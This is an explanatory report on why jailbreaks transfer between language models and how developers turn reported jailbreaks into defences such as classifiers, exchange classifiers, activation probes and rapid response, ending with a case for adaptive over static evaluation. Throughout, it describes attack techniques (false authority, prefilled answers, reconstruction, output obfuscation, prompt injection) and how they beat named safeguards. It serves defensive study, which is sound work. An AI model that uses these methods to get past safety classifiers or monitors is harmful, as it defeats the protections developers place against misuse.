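In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported that a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 also worked on the next model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers tested V4-Pro, an open-weight model, through DeepSeek's own service, with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request when they asked plainly. They then tried the V3.2 jailbreak, which someone had shared on social media, without changing it. It worked on 100% of the requests and took about 15 minutes of effort.

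Two other attacks, one claiming false authority and the other supplying the start of the model's answer, each succeeded on 99.6% of requests. No attack's success rate fell below 98% in any domain. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

DeepSeek could add a filter to its own service, but a public jailbreak stays useful on downloaded copies for as long as anyone uses them.

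We cannot infer from one surviving jailbreak what share of old jailbreaks survive an upgrade, and results from other developers' models suggest that the share can vary. The move from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 eliminated the universal biology jailbreaks that FAR.AI had found but not those in other domains, while GPT-6 Astra refused most of the cyber jailbreaks written to defeat OpenAI's earlier models. Jailbreaks probably survive mainly where the developer has not worked on the weakness they exploit. A new version may still be vulnerable to the old version's jailbreaks, even when those are public.

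### Why attacks transfer at all

The earliest explanation for transfer was shared training data. Zou and colleagues pointed out that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which made it partly a copy of GPT-3.5, the closed model on which their strings worked best. Researchers already knew that attacks on image classifiers transfer better between a model and its copies than between unrelated models. But the strings also sometimes worked on models from Anthropic and Google, so direct copying can't be the whole explanation. Zou and colleagues thought that some transfer might be normal between models trained on similar text.

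A second explanation concerns the models' internals. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models from three families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. For each of 10,000 ordinary prompts, it found the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly. It measured how alike two models were by how much these sets overlapped, then compared this overlap with how well a fixed set of jailbreaks transferred between the two.

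No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, and the relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among larger models. Strong jailbreaks also worked on both models in some dissimilar pairs, so similarity does not seem to be necessary for transfer. The correlation does not establish a cause, because models in one family often have similar data, safety training and representations, and any of these could be responsible.

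The failed transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2 looks like a counterexample, since the two models are presumably similar internally. The kind of attack may explain the difference. A search that uses one model's parameters can end up exploiting a quirk of that model, whereas a technique that exploits how models follow instructions should depend less on the specific model. The transfer may also have failed because the strings in that experiment were weak.

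The third explanation is safety training, for which Meade and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They divided their models into those trained on comparisons between better and worse answers and those trained only on examples of good answers. The first group was very hard to attack, even with strings made specifically for those models, while the second was easy to attack with strings from many sources.

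The difference did not show up when harmful requests were made without adversarial strings. Meade and colleagues trained Llama 2's base model on answers from its aligned version, and the resulting model gave harmful answers to an average of only 0.2% of these requests across five tests. But models that had learned to refuse by copying examples were still highly susceptible to the strings. Training on a safe model's answers evidently passes on its refusals much more readily than its robustness to adversarial strings.

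Models can also have similar gaps in their safety training. Xu and colleagues argue that persuasion and hidden tasks succeed because the prompt steers the model towards work that looks harmless, which safety training covers poorly in many models. This would explain why techniques transfer between models that have little else in common.

These explanations are compatible, and none of the studies tests one factor while holding the others fixed. But the strength of the target's safeguards seems to matter more than its resemblance to the source. Claude 2 in 2023 and the two strongest models in FAR.AI's test resisted attacks that worked on several others. Similarity is more useful for predicting which of the less protected models will be vulnerable to the same attacks.

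### Why a separate classifier can break transfer

An attacker who rehearses on an open-weight model learns how to defeat trained refusals. A hosted service may also have a classifier that the attacker has never seen. For an attack to work there, two things have to happen:

P(success) = P(passes classifier) × P(model complies | passes classifier).

Rehearsal mostly improves the second factor. It may even harm the first, if the search produces strange text that a classifier easily recognises.

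Xu and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe, in front of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. It cut the success of the automated search, their most transferable attack, by at least 99% on both models, but cut the success of persuasion by only 33% and 36%. If the same reductions applied to the transferred prompts, the success rate would fall from 43% to under 1% for the automated search and from 36% to about 23% for persuasion. On Llama 3, Llama Guard did not reduce the success of rewriting by another model at all.

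The benefit shrinks if the attack also transfers to the classifier, the shared failure NIST warns about. Timm and colleagues recommend independent filters on both requests and answers, but warn that disguised or indirect wording often gets past filters that read only text.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that Claude's chat website seemed to have a filter that rejected some requests before the model answered, which may have lowered their attack's success rate there. They doubted the filter would keep working, because earlier detectors for manipulated images had all failed once attackers targeted the detector and the model together. A separate classifier can stop an attack developed without it but may still fail against an adaptive attack that takes it into account.

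### Using transfer to catch jailbreaks

Defenders can also use transfer. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, propose sending each prompt to a tiny, poorly defended model first. If the prompt is a jailbreak, the tiny model may well give a harmful answer, and the system can block the prompt before it reaches the large model. The tiny model's answers can be bad because nobody needs to read them.

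In the main test, the draft model had 125 or 135 million parameters and wrote 20 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard labelled each answer, and the system blocked the prompt if more than 15% of the answers (at least four) were unsafe. Requiring several unsafe answers reduces false positives. If each answer to a harmless prompt independently has a 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag in 20 answers is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, but the chance of four or more is below 0.01%. A jailbreak that produces an unsafe answer 30% of the time would still be blocked about 89% of the time.

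The defence therefore does not need every jailbreak to transfer, and many did not. Prompts from one automated search, which uses the model's parameters, transferred from large models to the tiny ones at rates of up to 88%. For a second search, which gradually evolves readable prompts, the highest rate was 53% and most were below 20%. Transfer rates were generally higher for hacking and violence than for fraud or illegal drugs.

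The results followed the same pattern. The draft-model system missed 32.4% fewer attacks on average than Llama Guard reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for the first search but only 7.74% for the second. Both systems let through 98% of harmless prompts. The draft-model system took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to reject an attack, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for the guard alone. Waiting to check the large model's full answer could take over five minutes on the researchers' hardware.

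The harmless prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and general-knowledge tasks, so they do not show how many legitimate questions about biology or computer security the system would block. The large models it protected, Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 72B and Phi-3-medium, are well behind current ones.

The obvious countermeasure is a prompt that works on the large model but not on the tiny one. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the two models divide text into different tokens, which hinders a search that uses both models' parameters, but they did not test this. Their argument also does not cover attacks written in plain language, which need no access to either model's tokens. Disguised requests could be a particular problem, since a tiny model may give a harmless answer because it cannot understand the disguise, as often happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo in the 2023 tests by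 Wei and colleagues. The gap in ability between a current flagship model and one with 125 million parameters is much wider than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

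## How does a jailbreak finding become a defence?

A jailbreak finding usually starts as one conversation in which a safeguard failed. The developer has to reproduce the failure, judge how serious it is, work out what else would fail in the same way, and change a safeguard without blocking too many ordinary users. Then testers attack the new version. This resembles fixing a software bug, but there is rarely a faulty line of code to correct, and blocking one prompt does little to stop the same idea in different words.

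### Reporting and reproducing the failure

Many companies make it difficult even to report a vulnerability, which is the first step. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

A useful report lets the developer repeat the attack. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports identify the system, the time, the steps that reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. Reports should also include how often the bad output occurs, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If a jailbreak works once in 200 tries, an engineer who tries it five times has a 97.5% chance of never seeing it work.

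Developers can also look for jailbreaks without waiting for a report. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a safeguard that monitors live traffic for new kinds of jailbreak and new categories of harmful request, and retrains its classifier when it confirms one. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for new jailbreak papers and datasets, for example every week or month. This system can learn only from published attacks, so it would miss one that a criminal keeps secret.

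Reproducing an attack also helps show which component failed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a report that looked like a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's system. The cause was a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Retraining the classifier would not have helped, because it had already correctly flagged the answer.

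### Judging severity

In Anthropic's tests, a jailbreak counts as successful if the answer to a weapons question gives at least half the detail that an unprotected model would. To measure this, one language model lists the key points in the unprotected model's answers, and another checks how many of them appear in the jailbroken answer.

Attackers can exploit this scoring. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring reports came from answers that scored well because they were very long, or from questions the attacker had reworded until they were nearly harmless. A high score can therefore overstate how much an attacker would gain.

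Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks also considers how easily someone could find and use them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers generally grade reports themselves, often using criteria they don't publish, and decide alone how quickly to act. A company that advertises its resistance to jailbreaks has a reason to understate their severity.

### Deciding which layer to change

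The right repair depends on where the failure occurred. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers began attacking the company's biology safeguards in May 2025. Some reports led to engineering changes in the product, some to corrections to policy enforcement, and others to more training for the company's classifiers. For example, the testers found routes for harmful content to enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI closed them by changing the product's configuration.

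To repair refusal training, the developer collects successful attacks, pairs them with the refusals it wanted, and trains the model on those examples. Sharma and colleagues say this approach is common in training leading models, but in their preliminary experiments it did not reliably generalise, for example from ordinary text to code. This was one reason they turned to classifiers. A developer can also replace a classifier without retraining the main model.

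They compared the layers by replaying a random 10% of the prompts from their red-teaming programme. The attack success rate was about 16% on a model with no refusal training and 14% on the ordinary model. Adding a classifier that read the prompt lowered it to 2%, and adding another that read the answer lowered it to 0.5%. The unprotected model's rate was probably so low because attackers had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the safeguards.

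Changes to monitoring can make an attack harder to develop even if they do not block the finished attack. OpenAI tested its monitoring against universal jailbreaks that the Institute had found and used the results to improve it. By the end of the most intensive testing, according to OpenAI, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. The company had turned off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary user who triggered that many flags would probably have been banned before finishing.

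### Turning one example into many

A developer that trains only on the reported prompt may block little else. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether one example could be enough to defend against a whole class of attacks. They used six attack methods, including persuading the model to change its rules, gradual escalation, planted examples and encoding. They also prepared a variant of each method that was not used to train the defences.

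Another language model summarised the strategy behind each observed jailbreak and wrote similar attacks for other harmful requests. The researchers call this "proliferation" and made 1,000 attempts for each method. They used these attacks, together with ordinary user prompts, to build five defences for GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

The best defence was a retrained classifier that read the user's prompt. After training on one observed example of each method, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 99.6% for new attacks using the same methods and by 93.6% for the unseen variants. Much of the improvement came from proliferation. The average ASR across both tests was 12% when the classifier was trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% when it was trained on the full set of generated attacks.

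Another defence used a language model to write text-matching patterns. It reduced the attack success rate more than fifteenfold on the original jailbreak methods but did much worse on the variants, presumably because their wording no longer matched the patterns.

The retrained classifier refused few additional harmless prompts, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it may have partly adapted to the public collection that supplied the harmless prompts for both training and testing. They also wrote the attack variants themselves and did not let attackers keep working against the updated defence. Their results are good evidence that a developer can quickly block close variants of a known attack, but do not show how long the new defence would last.

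*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested repeated updates on jailbreaks that its classifier had not seen. Its defence took between two and 38 update steps to reach its best success rate, with a median of two. More complex attacks generally took more updates. *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that attackers could corrupt the training data used for rapid response, so developers need to check reported examples before training on them.

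These results bear on a disagreement about how quickly companies can fix jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google argues that fixes take long-term work across several disciplines, so ordinary disclosure programmes are a poor fit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of attacks from a few examples. Rapid response supports their view when the existing classifier can learn to recognise the attack. But it can't fix a classifier that lacks the information it needs, which was part of the problem with Anthropic's first system.

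Responding quickly also helps less if one answer can do serious damage. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response works best when attackers need a long series of answers, or when they try a new jailbreak on less harmful requests first. In both cases, the developer has a chance to notice and fix the weakness before much harm occurs.

### Constitutional Classifiers: starting with rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, described in January 2025, can be built without starting from a reported jailbreak. The developer first writes a "constitution", a list of content the classifiers should allow or block. For chemical weapons, the rules might allow explanations of school chemistry but block help with obtaining restricted chemicals. The allowed categories matter because a classifier that learns only what to block may also block harmless questions on the same subject.

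A language model without refusal training then writes harmful and harmless questions for each category, with answers. Other software rewrites these examples, translates them and applies known jailbreak techniques to them. The developer adds examples from automated red-teaming and ordinary conversations. When testers find a new weakness, the developer can change the rules or add the technique that exposed it to the process, then generate a new set of training data.

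Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers. The second had to work while the model was still generating, because users expect to see an answer as it appears. At each token, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. The system stopped the answer as soon as this estimate exceeded a threshold.

The highest estimate so far is therefore what matters, since later harmless text cannot undo an earlier decision to stop. Training gradually moved from the estimate at the current token to the highest estimate up to that point:

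training estimate = (1 − *ω*) × *pₜ* + *ω* × max(*p₁*, …, *pₜ*)

The value of *ω* rose from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Starting with the maximum would have made learning less stable, because only the highest-scoring token would have received a training signal.

The researchers then tried different combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within three limits on false positives. On ordinary conversations with several turns, for example, the refusal rate could rise by no more than half a percentage point.

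Their prototype had no such restraint and refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service. It was useful for testing whether a classifier could stop determined attackers, but far too strict for customers. A later version, with rules about chemical weapons, lowered the attack success rate in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic and 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

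### Why the classifier had to see the question

Further attacks exposed two weaknesses in this design. In a reconstruction attack, the user spreads pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless-looking text, and the model puts them together. The classifier that reads the prompt may not recognise the pieces. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for example by using harmless names for dangerous substances. Sometimes the answer looks innocent to a reader who hasn't seen the question.

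Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar attacks by government testers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers had unusually good access, including to the safeguards' design, prototypes and the classifiers' scores. Anthropic fixed some flaws individually, such as one in which a false claim of human review got content past an early classifier. A universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges by encoding them led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking just that attack.

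Cunningham and colleagues described a redesigned system in January 2026. They replaced the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt, then checks the answer in small batches alongside the prompt. It can detect when harmless-looking pieces become harmful in the answer, or when the prompt has given ordinary words a different meaning.

This change did not require a new training method. The researchers found that their existing prompt classifier also worked well as an exchange classifier. But this classifier was larger than the old answer classifier and had to keep checking throughout the answer, so the new system cost about 50% more to run than the previous safeguards.

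### Did the new design make serious jailbreaks rarer?

Human red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities (the "high-risk" jailbreaks that answer more than five of eight questions) in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rates were

13 ÷ 695 = 0.0187 per thousand queries, and

2 ÷ 226 = 0.0088 per thousand queries.

The new system's rate was less than half as high, but two discoveries are too few to measure it precisely. The exact 95% Poisson interval, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a count of rare events, is 6.92 to 22.23 for the old system's 13 discoveries and 0.24 to 7.22 for the new system's two. Adjusted for the number of queries, that is 0.010–0.032 discoveries per thousand queries for the old system and 0.001–0.032 for the new one.

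The intervals overlap almost entirely. If both systems were equally hard to break and 15 discoveries were split randomly between them in proportion to the number of queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about 25% of the time. The result is encouraging but does not establish that the redesign reduced the number of vulnerabilities. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats queries as independent, while red-teamers make long series of related attempts.

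The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the old classifiers and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues do not think this affected the comparison much, because earlier work suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. But attackers had to get a useful answer from the model as well as evade the classifier, so a difference between the models could still have mattered.

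The exchange classifier also has information that the old answer classifier lacked, which is a good technical reason to expect it to do better. Attack development times also suggest that it does better. The four attacks that answered all eight questions on the old system took an average of 27 hours each to develop, by the red-teamers' own estimates. The only attack that did so on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. With just one example, this comparison adds only a little evidence.

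### Screening cheaply before checking carefully

To reduce the cost, the researchers added a smaller classifier that reads every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. This first check can flag many harmless exchanges because they get another check instead of an immediate refusal. Let *c₁* be the cost of the first check, *c₂* the cost of the second and *f* the share of exchanges that need it. The average cost is

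*c₁* + *f* × *c₂*.

The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one, and about 10% of traffic went to the second stage. Average compute was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 times that of the larger classifier alone. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, so reducing the second stage's compute would save little. With newer models and more efficient software, the complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone.

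Red-teamers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to this two-stage system, or 0.0088 per thousand. The system matched the exchange classifier's measured rate while using much less compute. However, experts working outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system.

### Reading the model's internal activity

The next version replaced the first classifier with an activation probe, which reads the protected model's internal activity. The model already produces this activity when it writes an answer, so the probe needs very little extra computation. At token *t*, let *ψₜ* be the list of numbers that represents the model's activity. The probe calculates

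*zₜ* = *W* · *ψₜ* + *b*, and *pₜ* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*zₜ*)).

Training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. Each weight determines how much one part of the model's activity raises or lowers the score *zₜ*. The second formula turns this score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, 3 gives about 95%, and −3 gives about 5%.

A single token can produce a misleadingly high score, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training. Suppose one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −4. The first token alone would give an estimated probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score of −3.25 gives less than 4%. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this takes less memory.

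Training also has to deal with answers that start harmlessly and become harmful later. The label applies to the whole exchange, but penalising the probe for judging the opening to be harmless would teach it the wrong lesson. The researchers therefore gave more weight in training to tokens with high average scores. If *z̄ₜ* is the average score at token *t*, its weight is

*qₜ* = *e*^(*z̄ₜ*/*τ*) ÷ Σₛ *e*^(*z̄ₛ*/*τ*),

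where the sum covers all the positions in the exchange. They set *τ* to 1. A position with an average score of 3 then gets about 3,000 times as much weight as one with −5. This lets the probe treat the opening as harmless, but penalises it heavily for a confident warning in a harmless exchange, where one mistaken warning could block the rest of the answer.

The researchers tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work had never contributed to classifier training. The best probe, which read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, almost as low as that of a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

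Averaging the scores of the probe and the separate classifier worked better than using either alone. The two made different mistakes more often than a pair of separate classifiers did, so each could catch some attacks that the other missed. The researchers chose the best weighting using the test data, which could slightly inflate the result, but equal weighting did almost as well.

Anthropic suggests that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its final answer. The probe's results fit this idea, but the attacks used to test it were fixed in advance. Kirch and colleagues had found that probes on smaller models often failed on attack methods missing from their training data, so success on known methods does not show that a probe will detect new ones.

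### The final system under attack

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange. When its score is high enough, the system asks the separate classifier for a second score and calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −1, for example, the final score is 0.65. The classifier's lower score makes a refusal less likely but does not automatically cancel out the probe's score.

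Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. No attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The table below gives the results Cunningham and colleagues reported, with Poisson intervals calculated from their counts.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand (95% interval) | Added computing cost, relative to the old system | Refusals on real traffic |
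|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest measured rate, but its interval overlaps all the others. For the last two systems, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers more guidance and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped the attackers, so the newer systems may look weaker than they would have under the original rules. The final system also guarded yet another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

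Anthropic says that no red-teamer had found a universal jailbreak for this system when it announced the results. This claim counts a jailbreak as universal only if it gets answers to all eight questions. The one serious vulnerability produced answers to at least six, which would meet the company's more general definition, under which a jailbreak must work on most questions in a domain.

### What a patch costs

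The reduction in compute is much clearer than the reduction in vulnerabilities. With the probe, the first check takes almost no compute, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes to the larger classifier. The formula above then gives about 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the earlier two-stage system, which is nearly eight times as much. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas its first-generation classifiers added 23.7% for the model they protected.

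Refusals also fell, but the 87% drop that Anthropic advertises overstates what the new design contributed. It compares the first-generation study, which reported an increase of 0.38 percentage points on real traffic, with the final system, which flagged 0.05% of real traffic during a month of testing. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the old system, it refused only 0.073%. The final system's rate was about 32% lower than that, but higher than the rates for the two intermediate systems.

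The original figure also came from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied similar methods to a broader set of rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. The later classifiers covered this broader range with far fewer refusals, so some of the improvement must have come from better training or different thresholds rather than from letting the classifier see the question or adding the probe.

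Even a refusal rate of 0.05% can affect many people. If ten of every million exchanges are serious attacks, a safeguard that catches 95% of them and blocks 0.05% of harmless exchanges would stop nine or ten attacks per million exchanges and block about 500 harmless ones. The average refusal rate also matters less to people with harmless questions than the rate in their own field. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, although all had the same refusal rate on general conversations.

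A patch can shift this inconvenience onto a particular group, as the June 2026 cyber patch for Fable 5 did with programmers. Biology users had faced a similar inconvenience since the model's launch, because Anthropic sent almost all their queries to a less capable model. Anthropic accepted this because it considered the possible harm from misuse too great.

The same process can later make a safeguard less strict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the August update cut biology requests sent to the less capable model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, test results and school biology became much less likely to trigger the classifier, but it still blocked work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

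Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful and potentially dangerous research requests. The company did not publish attack success rates from before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell how much jailbreak resistance, if any, it gave up to reduce false positives.

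## Do defences built from known attacks stop new ones?

Developers usually check a repaired safeguard by running known attacks against it. This is a static evaluation, because the attacks don't change in response to the safeguard. In an adaptive evaluation, attackers study the safeguard and keep changing their attacks to get past it. Safeguards that look almost perfect in static evaluations have often failed badly in adaptive ones.

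### What a list of old attacks can show

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so a defence is only as strong as its resistance to the best attack anyone could make. Let *A* be all possible attacks and *L* the list that a developer tests. Since *L* is part of *A*,

highest ASR in *L* ≤ highest ASR in *A*.

A static test, which uses a fixed list of known attacks, can reveal a weak defence, but a good score doesn't prove the defence is strong. Developers often build the defence from the same attacks or similar ones. Training against the listed attacks pushes their success rate towards zero but may hardly lower the success rate of new attacks.

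This kind of overfitting matters less in ordinary machine learning because future inputs mostly resemble past ones, whereas attackers look for inputs that don't. Nasr and colleagues observe that the defences with almost perfect scores on standard tests often give way most easily once someone tries a new attack.

Old attacks are still useful for checking that a fixed weakness has not come back. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods for this reason, and also ran new rounds of automated attacks. Under the minimal standard that Timm and colleagues set out, developers need to stop only known or easily discovered attacks.

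Adaptive evaluation follows the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Designs leak, attackers can learn a lot about them by probing, and a leaked design is harder to replace than a leaked key. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend that companies give human red-teamers the details of every defence they test.

### The precedent in image classification

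Researchers had already learned this lesson with image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence's developers had claimed it would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

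Seven of the nine defences shared a flaw. The standard attack calculates how each small change to an image would affect the classifier's error, then makes the changes that increase it. These seven made that calculation useless or misleading, but images that fooled the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues worked around the disrupted calculation and broke six of the defences completely, reducing accuracy to 9% or less, and the seventh partly.

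The other two defences used adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacks. The stronger one generated new attacks against the current classifier throughout training, and the resulting classifier still labelled 47% of images correctly under attack. This partial success applies mainly to the type of image change used in training.

The share of new defences tested adaptively then rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless broke all 13 of the recent defences they examined. Many of the teams that built these defences had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own, which made it a static attack.

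The comparison between image defences and language-model defences has limits. Algorithms that need little computation break image defences far better than people do, but skilled people still often beat algorithms at jailbreaking language models. The precedent is a good reason to distrust static tests, though it does not show that every language-model defence will fail as easily.

### Twelve defences and their adaptive attackers

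*The Attacker Moves Second*, released in October 2025 by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, repeated the exercise for language models. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences of four kinds. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Only two of the defences target jailbreaks, while the other ten are meant to stop prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material the model reads.

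| Kind of defence | Defence | Aimed at | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | RPO | Jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | 95% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Prompt injection | 90% |
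| Filter | PromptGuard | Prompt injection | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Prompt injection | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Prompt injection | 95% |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the figure for MELON is for Llama 3.3 70B. The tests also used different tasks, so the table does not rank the defences.

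Prompting defences add instructions that restate how the model should behave. One such defence, RPO, automatically optimises its instructions against earlier attacks. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with these defences and those that worked without them.

The training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2% on a static benchmark, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against new ones.

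PIGuard was the most effective of the filters, but it cut the share of legitimate tasks the Gemini assistant completed from 74% with no defence to 39%. PromptGuard barely reduced the assistant's usefulness but stopped very few attacks. A version of PromptGuard had stopped the strongest attack in *JailbreakRadar*, but the makers of that jailbreak had not adapted it to the filter.

Secret-knowledge defences run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. One of them, MELON, allows a direct test of Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows its design. The automated attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the design and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Keeping the design secret therefore helped somewhat, but most attacks succeeded anyway.

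The choice of model also mattered. With no added defence, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the most robust model in the study, resisted all of the benchmark's static attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time. With a defence added, the adaptive attack's success rate ranged from 47% (Spotlighting) to 81% (Protect AI), so the headline figure of over 90% does not hold for this model.

The evidence on jailbreaks rests on two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites independent support for the Circuit Breakers result: earlier work by Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% attack success against it, using access to the model's parameters. Neither defence resembles the classifiers that now protect the leading hosted models, and the study's attackers had ample computing power. The study is strong evidence that static scores mislead, but these limits make it much weaker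 evidence about how long a well-defended commercial service would resist attack.

### What 500 people found

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition, limited to prompt injection, with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of the 40 challenges gave participants an AI assistant to mislead, sometimes protected by a defence that the organisers did not mention. Participants could watch the assistant work and then revise their attempt. They succeeded in every scenario, while the benchmark's static attack succeeded in none.

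On 29 scenarios that both people and an automated attack had tried, the people collectively succeeded in all 29 and the automated attack in 69%, but a typical participant was not necessarily better than the automated attack. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated attack. Much of the group's advantage seems to have come from having many people with different ideas.

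Most individual submissions failed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and only 0.4% with MELON. These rates use a stricter rule, under which the assistant must also finish the user's own task. Other defences seemed to make attacks more likely to succeed. With PromptGuard, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%, perhaps because participants were reusing ideas that had already worked. The rates are too noisy to rank defences, but a defence that can be broken may still stop nearly every attempt, as MELON did.

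### Adaptive attacks on current systems

It is no longer safe to assume that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they could not be, because each defence needed its own careful analysis. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated method had found universal jailbreaks for two of the best-defended systems, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. *Claudini* (2026) showed that AI agents can devise new attack algorithms, and proposed that any new defence should at least be tested against such automated research.

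Static and adaptive tests also give different results for newer models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol among its 1,500 fixed attacks. Yet *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, cites OpenAI's system card as reporting that the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it mitigated those specific attacks, so FAR.AI may have faced stronger safeguards. Even so, a developer that relied only on the static result would have missed the jailbreaks the institute found.

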